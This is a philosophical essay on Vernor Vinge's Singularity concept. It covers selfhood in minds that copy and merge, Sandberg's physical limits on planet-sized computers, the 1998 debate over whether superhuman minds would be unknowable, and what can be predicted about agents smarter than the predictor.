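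Groups of people already change size to suit a problem, though their members remain separate. Vinge gave a talk on "group minds" at Singularity University in 2012. According to *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, an account by the talk's host, he meant the technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together at unprecedented speed and scale. Vinge sorted such groups by size (from two members to seven billion), lifespan (from seconds to indefinite), response time (from microseconds to days), who ran them, and how quickly they could change their goals. These attributes make it possible to compare a crowd that gathers online for an afternoon with one that lasts for decades, without first deciding whether either has a mind in any deeper sense.

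### Telling self from other by bandwidth

Vinge suggested that people might one day distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He gave this idea only part of a sentence, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. The parts of a brain exchange far more information with each other than two people do, and the boundary of a person lies where the rate of exchange drops. If two minds were connected as well as the parts within each, there would be no drop to mark a boundary between them. Reducing the bandwidth would restore the boundary. By this test, selfhood is a matter of degree, and the number of selves in a group could change within hours.

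A bandwidth test for whether two minds have become one would have to count only the information that reaches the parts of a mind involved in memory and decisions. Two friends on a video call exchange around a million bits a second but remain two people. Most of those bits describe a picture, and very few affect what either friend remembers or decides.

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This sharply reduces the bandwidth between the halves, but Sandberg mentions that the conscious mind still experiences itself as a single mind afterwards. The operation does divide something, since in laboratory tests one half of such a brain can respond to something the other half has not seen. But the two halves still share a body, a past and some connections deeper in the brain, which suggests that bandwidth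 is at most one of several things that hold a self together.

### The persistent self and the ethics built on it

Vinge thought our ideas of good and evil assumed "isolated, immutable minds" with only weak links between them. He gave no examples, but promises, guilt and property all presuppose that whoever acted remains a single, separate person. It is unclear whether a debtor and her copy would both owe the money, or whom a court should punish if a murderer merged with an innocent person.

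Not all ethics depends on this. A rule against causing pain requires only that someone is in pain now, even if the same individual won't exist next week. Vinge expected some ethical notions to apply in the new era. Besides the bandwidth rule, he suggested I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. This rule depends only on who is greater than whom, so it could still apply to minds that copy and merge a good deal. Vinge admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains.

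Vinge also concluded that the self is impermanent by thinking about immortality. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a tape loop and would hardly seem a person. It would have to grow, and once it was great enough it might feel little kinship with its original self. In his 1998 reply to the writer Damien Broderick, Vinge said that he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million he would have to become something greater.

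The "few thousand years" in this argument can't come from capacity alone. A memory of 10^15 bits has 2 to the power of 10^15 possible states, far too many to run through in the lifetime of any star. In his paper, Sandberg considers whether life could go on forever without repeating itself, and notes that the number of bits needed grows only as the logarithm of time, as it does for a simple counter. A mind that lived a million times longer could therefore avoid exact repetition with about 20 extra bits. Vinge feared that somebody with a fixed capacity would run out of new things to think, or get stuck in habits. That may well be true of people, but applying it to minds in general assumes that they resemble human minds, even though the argument seems to be about capacity.

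Copying and merging also make it unclear what would compete with what. Vinge (2010), in the notes for a talk called "Species of Mind", asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought that finding or creating an answer might matter more than anything else to long-term optimism. If minds could only copy themselves whole, then whole selves would compete, much as animals do. If they could trade parts, a useful skill might spread through thousands of minds and outlast the selves that carried it. Vinge used bacteria that share genes as a model, and they are closer to the second case, but his notes left the question open.

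MERLOT's *Species of Mind*, a catalogue entry for the video of Vinge's talk, describes how people have long outsourced parts of their thinking, using writing as memory and money to compare very different things. Vinge expected this to lead to several kinds of superhuman intelligence. He had come to think that the best precedent might be the Cambrian Explosion, when many complex new forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago, and he wondered whether the first minds to arrive would block the others. He also argued, without relying on a precedent, that however good the networks become, the human side of any combination of people and machines is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

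### A million times faster

Vinge chose a million-fold speedup only as an illustration, but it is a reasonable ratio of circuit speed to neuron speed. In Sandberg's paper, a neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, and the semiconductor circuits of 1999 could switch in about a nanosecond, a million times faster. A whole mind would speed up by less than this if the work of one neuron took many switching operations.

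A mind running at a million times human speed would experience a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, in one week of outside time. That is nearly four times as long as people have had writing. If a person spoke to it at the usual rate of about six syllables a second, it would wait almost two subjective days for each syllable.

How well a link connects two minds also depends on how fast they think. If two minds ran a million times faster than ours, a link of a million bits a second would carry only one bit per subjective second. That is about a fortieth of the rate of human speech, so they would be more isolated from each other than two people talking. A test for selfhood based on bandwidth would therefore have to measure it relative to the minds' speed.

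The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large mind can communicate. Light takes 0.48 seconds to travel the width of Jupiter, about 143,000 kilometres. To a mind of that size running a million times faster than ours, the delay would feel like five and a half days, and a question and its answer would take eleven. More bandwidth would let each message carry more, but wouldn't make it arrive sooner. The mind therefore could not have a quick thought that involved all of it. It would have to work as loosely connected parts that kept thinking between messages. These parts might count as one self if the test considered only bandwidth, but as thousands if it also considered delay.

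"Subjective days" is a human unit, since it means the amount of thinking a person would do in a day. Sandberg used a more neutral one:

S = length of the system / (speed of its signals × time for one processing cycle)

S is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. For a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a cycle of one millisecond, S is about 1. For the internet of 1999, it was about 3. Parts of a system with a very high S do a lot of computation before they receive signals from one another.

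The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could therefore be at most 30,000 kilometres wide before signal delays slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, the limit would be 30 metres. A mind as wide as Jupiter would be almost five times the limit even at human speed.

Sandberg thought larger minds could still have some unity. The brain as a whole is slow, but people react quickly because fast low-level systems do most of the work and slower high-level ones step in when needed. Experiments suggest that the conscious mind then credits itself with things that lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with more such levels could be much larger, with a slow top level that felt as if it was doing everything in real time. In a later post, *Just how efficient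 can a Jupiter brain be?*, he calculated that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could run at only about 25 cycles a second if all its parts had to stay synchronised. A civilisation of fast minds arranged in levels might find that the universe moved at a convenient pace, even though it seemed frozen to each member.

The conjecture about levels is partly an analogy with the human brain, in which a slow top level can sit above fast lower ones without any feeling of disunity. But the delays in the brain last only a fraction of a second. If the lower levels thought independently for years between reports, the mind might not feel unified, because they might have formed plans of their own.

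### Jupiter brains

"Jupiter brain" is a name from 1990s mailing lists for a planet-sized computer. The name is a little misleading, because gravity would crush a solid computer as large as Jupiter. Sandberg estimated that a compact ball of diamond would become unstable at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the earth's and a seventh of Jupiter's. Halving the density would double the possible radius and allow four times the mass, but signals would have to travel further.

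Heat is a tighter limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature. At room temperature the minimum is only about 3 × 10^-21 joules, but a computer with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10^15 times a second, would give off 2.8 million watts from every cubic centimetre and vaporise. A computer can in principle avoid most of this heat by working reversibly, which means never erasing anything. But it can't correct errors reversibly, and it can't reliably undo what it learns from an unpredictable outside world. Sandberg remarked that a planet-sized civilisation might choose to ignore the outside world, since dealing with it uses energy.

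A larger ball also has more volume for each square metre of surface, so it has more trouble getting rid of its heat. According to Sandberg's post, a ball that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain would melt if its radius were more than 2 kilometres and it could lose heat only by radiation. Pumps and radiators would help, but they would take up space and lengthen delays. Running more slowly helps more. One design he considered could have a radius of up to 470 metres at full speed. At 3 per cent of that speed, it would produce a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre and could be a thousand times wider. Despite the lower speed, the larger ball would do about 30 million times as much computing in total.

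A large, cold, slow machine can do the most computing, but a quick and unified mind has to be small. Anyone who imagines a superhuman mind as both planet-sized and very fast has to say which description applies to the mind as a whole.

Sandberg's paper ends with three imaginary designs. Zeus is a cold sphere of diamond-like material. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, as far from it as the earth is from the sun. Chronos, made from the stars of a collapsed cluster, is a ball of quark matter, which is far denser than any ordinary substance. The table gives Sandberg's figures, except for the delay across Chronos, which follows from its size.

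| Design | Size | Bits it could erase per second | Delay between distant parts | Cycles during that delay (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km in radius | 2.6 × 10^32 | about 0.03 seconds | 4 × 10^10 |
| Uranos | 150 million km in radius | 7.9 × 10^45 | 660 seconds | 6.7 × 10^14 |
| Chronos | 100 km in radius | 7 × 10^53 | less than 0.001 seconds | 3 × 10^20 |

Chronos is the smallest of the three and has by far the highest S. Its parts would work on the timescale of nuclear reactions, so each part would complete more processing steps while a signal crossed Chronos than a machine in the swarm would while a signal crossed the swarm.

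Zeus would consist almost entirely of wiring. Sandberg gave each processing node about a hundred links and assumed that one in a hundred would be long. The wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, and the most compact arrangement puts the nodes in a shell about 1,350 metres thick around a ball of connections. This looks rather like the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Sandberg arrived at this likeness by calculation, whereas Vinge had to assume the likenesses in his analogies from the start.

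In a mailing-list message titled *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains obsolete. He wrote that something the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. In a longer paper, Bradbury (1999) described "Matrioshka Brains", which would use a star's entire output, about 10^26 watts, and all the useful building material in its solar system. On Sandberg's figures, Uranos could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, which supports Bradbury if computing power is the aim. But the parts of Uranos would be much less closely connected. The average delay between them would be 11 minutes, which would be about 21 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

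### How far the method reaches

Some of Sandberg's numbers are wrong. He gives Zeus about a billion times more nodes than would fit into its skin, and his estimate of Uranos's advantage over Zeus is far larger than his other figures allow. The problem with Chronos is worse, because by his formula for a body that doesn't rotate, its mass would form a black hole at a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, thousands of times larger than Chronos itself. He relied on rotation to prevent the collapse, which is hard to believe at that size. But a reader can find these mistakes with a calculator, while nobody can check in the same way whether a superhuman mind would be like a bacterium. Correcting the mistakes also leaves his arguments about delay and heat intact.

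The results also depend on known physics. Sandberg noted that with wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between remote parts of space, a system could spread across the universe and still have short internal delays. A superhuman mind might discover something of the kind. But physicists have looked for exceptions to the speed-of-light limit for more than a century, so assuming that the limit holds is much safer than any assumption in the analogies with animals and companies.

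Hardware may be a poor guide to what a mind can do. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, raised the possibility that the effectiveness of software can grow only with the logarithm of the speed, bandwidth and memory of the machine it runs on. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, and a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. He had proposed this in 1998 as a reason why the Singularity might never come, but admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness" and was not claiming that the idea was true. Sandberg left software out of his paper, and allowed that limits on learning or computation might be stricter than the physical ones. A calculation from physics can set an upper limit on how much computing a mind could do, but it can't show that anybody would know how to use that much.

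We also can't infer what a mind would want from the physical limits. Bradbury criticised authors who give aliens human characteristics and interests, but his own Matrioshka Brains use all the power of a star, when physics shows only that they could. Sandberg was more careful, writing that nobody can predict how such machines would be used because that depends on their builders' needs or desires. Where he did expect minds to expand, he added a premise about competition for resources, which a solitary mind might not face.

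Vinge's own list of essential features is harder to test than Sandberg's, because words such as "self" and "merge" come from human life. When programmers merge two versions of a file, software combines the changes that don't conflict, and a person chooses between those that do. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for two minds with conflicting memories or loyalties, especially after 19,000 subjective years apart. Merging them might produce a mind that can't make decisions, or one in which the first mind has overwritten the second, just as easily as the single contented mind that the word "merge" suggests.

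It helps to restate each claim without words borrowed from descriptions of human minds, such as "self". "One computer can copy the state of another" already avoids them. "The self shrinks when the problem is easier" becomes "the system uses fewer processors for easier work". Data centres do this all day, and nobody thinks a self has shrunk. Yet the shrinking self was what Vinge found so strange about the post-human world. The system's speed, size and bandwidth don't settle whether it would have a self.

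## Could a human being understand a superhuman mind?

Vinge's unknowability claim got its most thorough public examination in 1998, when Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity in up to 1,500 words each. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic for long. Thirteen people sent comments, but I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who were also invited, did not. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and then for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

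The open discussion didn't stay focused for long either. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle", after deciding that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans. Another participant, Mitchell Porter, said he had found out what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, which confirmed that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings.

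The written comments were more useful, because several critics objected to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge noticed that his earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anybody could build a machine as clever as a person. This group mostly found that believable.

### Why goldfish don't understand us

Vinge compared people trying to understand post-humans to goldfish trying to understand people. Goldfish can't understand people, who are far more intelligent than they are, so people wouldn't understand post-humans, who would be far more intelligent than people. The analogy works only if goldfish fail because of the gap in intelligence, which is the kind of causal link that Bartha requires of a good analogy. Hanson argued that they fail for a different reason.

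Hanson began by asking whether minds really form a ladder on which each creature finds everything well above it incomprehensible. He wrote that the sciences of mind don't describe intelligence that way, because they recognise many abilities that can vary separately. Theories of language, logic and computation do distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Hanson thought that humans became general in this sense when they acquired language. Other animals have impressive skills but can do little to abstract from their experience or tell each other about it. The computers of 1998 had general capabilities but few useful skills, so only humans had both.

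He concluded that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can understand anything abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish can't understand anything abstractly, so they would fail to understand us however clever we were. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, made a similar point about dogs in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), since dogs don't understand each other very well either. This is a strong objection to the ladder, because if the gap in intelligence explained the failure, a dog should understand other dogs, and a goldfish should understand anything simpler than itself.

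Humans can think abstractly and have begun to learn about minds. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to us. He cited how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years as an example of how quickly they can take in a strange idea. He also thought that groups could manage what was too complex for any one person. He disagreed with Vinge that there was a point beyond which we could not see the future, and thought it became gradually harder to foresee with distance, as it always had.

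Part of this case is weaker than it looks. Hanson wrote that some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a project to give a computer a large store of everyday knowledge. Such a program can store statements and draw conclusions from them. A student who has memorized a theorem can do that too, but we wouldn't say the student understands it. The appeal to groups has a similar problem. A thousand specialists might together have an account of a superhuman mind that no single specialist could follow, and it would then be unclear whether any human being had understood that mind.

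Hanson's main argument also has a gap. He showed that there is an important line between goldfish and us, but there could be another one above us. His argument rules that out only if general systems are so general that nothing lies beyond them.

### Models good enough for an insect

Hal Finney, a software developer, accepted that we might be as far below post-humans as insects are below us, and asked what would follow. In a list discussion with colleagues, he pointed out that insects probably have no "understanding" at all, so we can't say that their understanding fails when they encounter humans. A proper comparison has to use something that insects do have.

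Finney approached the question through models of the world. A butterfly, even if it is a robot that evolution has programmed, has a model that lets it find flowers, avoid predators and know when it needs to rest. That model often works as well on humans as on everything else the insect has to deal with. Butterflies fly away from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have prospered alongside us without predicting anything else about us. By analogy, Finney wrote, we might correctly foresee a few simple things about how post-humans will behave while their thoughts remain far beyond us.

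This is a better analogy than the original, but Finney chose insects that have done well. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt roads, because asphalt reflects polarised light much as water does, and the eggs dry out. Their model had worked for millions of years, and it failed because people built roads for reasons that had nothing to do with mayflies. Insects also got their models through many generations of natural selection. People would have no such history with superhuman minds, but unlike mayflies, they can notice that a model has failed and quickly try another.

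### What Vinge conceded

Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he offered some considerations that supported his intuition. He said that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, "in particular analogies with distributed systems" (systems in which many computers work together over a network), and added, "Sorry!" These assumptions conflicted with the claim he was defending, that we can't know what superhumans would be like.

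In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) therefore fell back on a milder claim, which he still thought very credible, that post-human progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The only other statement he put beside it was that the creation of superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years. The milder claim only compares kinds of progress. It would be true if we understood the post-human world badly, but also if we understood it quite well with much more trouble than our ancestors had understanding electricity.

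Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to this. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". He granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of cognition "radically different from ours". He thought the real disagreement was about how soon all this would happen, and turned to that question.

Vinge was coming round to the "more level-headed view" behind his picture of a superhuman whose top level is no deeper than a person, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. To his credit, he admitted that he had no argument for that intuition.

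Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said that if the change came slowly, it was "a matter of life and death" that people should speculate about superhumans. Such speculation would make little sense if nobody could know anything about them, which suggests that in practice he held the milder view.

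Michael Lorrey had argued on the list, much as Moravec had in 1982, that people whose own intelligence was rising would see a receding horizon rather than a wall. Vinge granted this again on 19 September, but he thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", adding a smiley. He compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought that this missed the size of the change. Stewart Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge still held that the other side of the Singularity was unknowable.

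### If a computer can imitate me

The theory of computation offers a way to close the gap in Hanson's argument. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, now called universal, can imitate any other whose description is written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. They differ in speed and storage, but with enough time and memory, each can do any calculation that another can.

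Sullivan thought that human minds were universal too. In his written comment, he compared the difference between us and a superhuman mind to that between an old computer and a new one with thousands of times the memory. He saw no evidence that anything surpassed us in kind, as any computer surpasses a wristwatch. In a message to the list that July, Sullivan (1998) argued that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He allowed one exception, which was that we might run out of memory.

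The novelist Greg Egan has used the same comparison. In an interview from about 2009, he said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his twenty-year-old Amiga could do anything his new computer could, except respond to events in real time. He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. He thought that with enough patience and a very large notebook, people could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien civilisation had to tell them.

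Written out in full, the argument from computers has four steps.

1. A computer could do whatever a superhuman mind does.
2. A person with pen and paper can carry out any computer program.
3. So a person could carry out whatever a superhuman mind does.
4. So a person could understand whatever a superhuman mind understands.

Not everyone accepts the first premise, but anyone who expects superhuman minds to run on computers has to. The second is true if we ignore tiredness, mistakes and death. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to work through 10^15 steps, which a large computer can do in less than a second. People who make this argument know this, and claim only that a person could do the work in principle.

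The problem is the fourth step. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. His answers are perfect, though he doesn't know any Chinese. Searle meant this to show that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand something. Many people disagree and say that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the man does. Someone who spent 32 million years working through a superhuman thought on paper would be in the same position, and might finish with no idea what the thought was about.

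The physicist David Deutsch's version avoids this problem because it concerns explanation rather than imitation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers". He thinks that any creature able to invent and criticise explanations can come to explain anything explicable, using tools if its memory is too small or its thinking too slow. In his view, to claim that other minds could understand things we could not, however good our tools were, is to claim that the world is inexplicable, which he compares to belief in the supernatural.

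That answer seems too quick. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argued that each kind of mind forms concepts in its own ways, and that some properties may be beyond the reach of a particular kind. Monkeys can't grasp what an electron is, even though electrons are part of the natural world, and some natural properties might be beyond us in the same way. Deutsch would say that monkeys don't explain anything, so their limits aren't evidence about creatures that do. Hanson made the same point about goldfish. But Turing's theorem covers only calculation, and nobody has proved that human explanation has no upper limit.

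There is some evidence that a human being could. Our brains evolved while our ancestors were gathering food and dealing with their relatives, yet we have since worked out quantum theory and the geometry of curved space, neither of which was any use to those ancestors. A creature with a fixed set of concepts probably would not have got so far. But we can list only the things we have understood, so we can't infer much from that list about how many things we might fail to understand. Sullivan admitted that if he was wrong he might never know it. This is perhaps too gloomy, since if a superhuman mind kept getting things right for centuries, for reasons nobody could follow, that would be evidence against his view.

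### Four things that "understand" can mean

The two sides often meant different things by "understand". Nielsen, for example, equated "unknowable" with "unpredictable", and Sullivan complained in 2005 that people confused failing to predict something with being unable to understand it. Even apart from prediction, understanding a mind can mean knowing its general design, following a particular thought, keeping up with it as it thinks, or knowing what it is like to be that mind.

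Hanson's argument is mainly about the design of superhuman minds, and on this subject his case is stronger. Sandberg needed only human intelligence to work out that a planet-sized mind would have to think in loosely connected parts. Vinge's remarks about selves that copy and merge are also about design. Hanson pointed out that Vinge had drawn on existing ideas about minds when he first saw how strange future minds might be.

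Some designs are much harder to learn than others. An engineer can explain an engine because somebody planned it and gave each part a job. Nobody planned the human brain, and after more than a century of research, neuroscientists know much more about its cells than about how those cells produce a mind. A superhuman mind that had revised itself many times might be as untidy as the brain and far larger. We could probably know its general nature, as we know the general nature of our own brains.

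A person can learn in an afternoon how a chess program works and still be unable to see why it made a particular move. Similarly, even if we knew the design of a superhuman mind, whether we could understand one of its thoughts would depend on the thought.

One obstacle is that people can't consider many things together. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested people who were used to reading data, giving them graphs in which each variable's effect depended on all the others. The participants did worse with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Egan's notebook would help someone remember the variables but not see how all five worked together. People get round this limit by learning to treat several things as one, as a practised reader sees a word and not its letters. This takes long training, and nobody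 knows how far people could take it.

In *Singularity Analysis*, his longer response to the debate, Yudkowsky (1998) gave an example of a thought that would be hard to break down into parts. He imagined Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat him in 1997. This player might consciously consider a dozen positions, as a human does, but what he saw in each would already include the results of a million others he had examined automatically. If we asked him why he moved his bishop, he could tell us what he had seen, but he couldn't give us the million positions behind it in any form we could use.

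The reasons for a thought may also be impossible to shorten. We understand most things by leaving out nearly all the detail, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its molecules. Not everything can be simplified this way. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a description. A useful thought is much more orderly than a random string. But suppose a superhuman mind forecast a harvest from a million measurements, each of which shifted the result very slightly. We could check any one measurement, and see at harvest whether the forecast was right, but there might be no summary of the reasons short enough for us to understand.

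Missing concepts look like less of an obstacle. Yudkowsky proposed that a machine might have a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets people perceive shapes. He compared human programmers to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex. But human programmers do write programs, though slowly and with many mistakes. The mathematician Bernard Morin, who lost his sight at the age of six, helped to work out how to turn a sphere inside out, a problem that most sighted people can't picture. His case isn't quite the one Yudkowsky described, because he still had a visual cortex and had been able to see for some years, but it does show that people can reach an idea without the sense that seems made for it.

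In another of Yudkowsky's examples, six billion humans know a trillion words between them, while a machine that has heard only a hundred words has arrived at the concept of a letter. He meant this to show how a mind with little experience could outthink all of humanity. It also shows that a concept can be very hard to discover but easy to teach, since most children learn what a letter is before they are six. This is good evidence for Hanson, because a superhuman mind whose advantage lay in such concepts could teach them to us if it wanted to.

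Hanson and Deutsch are probably right about any thought that somebody can divide into small steps or replace with a shorter explanation, and Vinge is right about the rest. Nobody knows how much of a superhuman mind's thinking would be of each kind.

Vinge is clearly right that a person couldn't keep up with a superhuman mind, even one that is only weakly superhuman and never has a thought that a person couldn't have. If it ran at a million times human speed, a person would need about 2,700 years to follow one day of its thought.

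The defenders of universality don't dispute this. Egan made an exception for events in real time. Sullivan said that a detailed understanding of a greater mind might be obsolete by the time it arrived, and compared the problem to using an old computer to break a code while a much newer one changes the key every day. He still counted this as understanding, and a historian would agree, but it wouldn't be much use to anybody who had to respond to the mind at the time.

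In practice people would have to rely on summaries. Someone who listened to ordinary speech for 16 hours a day over 80 years would take in fewer than 7 × 10^10 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^15 bits that Moravec allowed for a human brain. The superhuman mind, or another like it, would have to choose which ten-thousandth to tell us, and we couldn't easily check whether it had left out something important.

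In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by listening to the echoes of its own cries. We can learn everything about how its sonar works and still not know how using it feels. If we imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, we learn only what it would be like for *us* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat, which is what Nagel wanted to know.

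Bostrom made a similar remark in his 1998 comment, where he imagined that post-humans might fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible and asked what their "hyper-blissful" experiences would feel like. In this sense, he said, post-humans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He added that we could still predict many of the things they did.

Vinge has the stronger case here too, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Nagel's example was the bat, which is much less intelligent than we are. The difficulty of imagining a mind from the inside depends on how different it is from ours, so a human upload that ran a million times faster might be easier to imagine than a bat. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, John Horgan reports that his fellow science journalist Philip Ball suggested human minds are a minuscule subset of the possible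 ones. If Ball is right, most superhuman minds would differ from ours more than bats' minds do. Bats are at least mammals, and Nagel thought we could be fairly sure that they feel some form of pain, fear and hunger. We couldn't assume even that about a superhuman mind. It might have no subjective experience at all, in which case there would be none for us to understand.

### Limits that nobody can set in advance

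The philosopher David Roden thinks that we can't know in advance how strange post-human minds could be. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he defines a post-human as any biological or technological descendant of ours that has become able to act independently of human society. Some philosophers have held that any mind must meet certain conditions, such as having beliefs that mostly fit together, or experiencing time as passing from a remembered past towards an expected future. If they are right, we already know something about the inner life of every post-human. Roden denies that we could establish such conditions by reflecting on our own minds.

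Roden's argument begins with ordinary human experience. Most people can hear the difference between two very similar notes played one after the other, but can't recognise either note an hour later. They evidently hear more than they can grasp or report. Roden calls this part of experience "dark". If reflection doesn't reveal everything about our own experience, it is a poor way to find out what all possible experience must be like.

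Roden leaves open whether we could understand post-humans, some of whom might be quite like us. His argument counts against Vinge's strong claim, which also sets a limit in advance, and against Egan's and Deutsch's confidence that abstract thinkers can all understand one another. It doesn't affect limits that come from physics, such as the time signals would take to cross a planet-sized mind, however strange that mind might be. Roden is therefore most persuasive about experience, where Vinge's position was already strong, and least persuasive about design.

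Roden thinks we could find out what post-humans are like only by meeting them or turning into them, and he accepts the odd consequence that we have an interest in making some. Vinge's embryo raises a problem for the second method. A person who became post-human might understand post-humans, but this wouldn't show that a human being could, unless she came back and explained it to the rest of us.

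## What can be predicted about a mind that outthinks the predictor?

People can often predict what someone will achieve without being able to say how. A person who barely knows the rules of chess can safely bet on Garry Kasparov to beat a beginner, though she couldn't guess his moves or follow his reasons for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we are in much the same position with superhuman minds. If so, we could still know something about the results of their thinking, even if Vinge is right that we would never understand the thoughts themselves.

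### Unknown moves and a known winner

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, much of which Yudkowsky wrote, argues that you cannot predict every move of a chess player who is better than you. If you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers played worse than it did, so they could not predict all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about a cleverer agent's exact actions with confidence about their outcome.

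Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist, claimed to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. The word "consistently" matters because a novice can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as when it has only one legal option. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this unpredictability requires a domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman player would have no advantage and its moves would not be surprising.

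Someone could in principle work out Deep Blue's moves by following its program on paper, but at one position a second, a move that took the machine three minutes would take them more than 1,100 years.

Chess federations rate players by the Elo system, which puts a number on the confidence. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula does not use the position on the board. A spectator who knows only that the ratings differ by 800 points can expect the stronger player to score about 99 points in 100 games, but if she guesses the next move at random from 30 legal moves, she will be right only about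 once in 30 tries.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and asked what a spectator who thinks Kasparov is better really believes. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be about the kind of position in which the game will end. It is a real belief, because a vast number of possible final positions would prove it wrong.

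Your guesses about a chess player's moves don't contain your forecast of the game's result. Arbital's entry shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your guesses about the next move are then identical for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. You can hold both sets of beliefs only because you can't calculate how all the possible games would continue.

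Some of Yudkowsky's readers were unimpressed. One said that a pinball also reaches the hole by an unpredictable path, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another replied that if you know the probabilities at each bumper, you can work out where the ball will end up, but to predict the result of Kasparov's game you also need to know that he is trying to win. A third said that when he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are there. He concluded that there is nothing strange about knowing a result without knowing the actions that lead to it.

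The thermostat example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than it weakens it, because it shows that the inference doesn't require the system to resemble a person. But we trust a thermostat because we know its setting and have seen thermostats work.

### Taking away the chessboard

The forecast that Deep Blue will win relies on a known goal, fixed rules and a measured gap in skill. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows what the goal contributes. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. If he didn't know where his friend wanted to go, he could infer from the friend's driving skill only that they would probably get there. Similarly, if Kasparov has decided to let a child win, his skill makes him more likely to lose.

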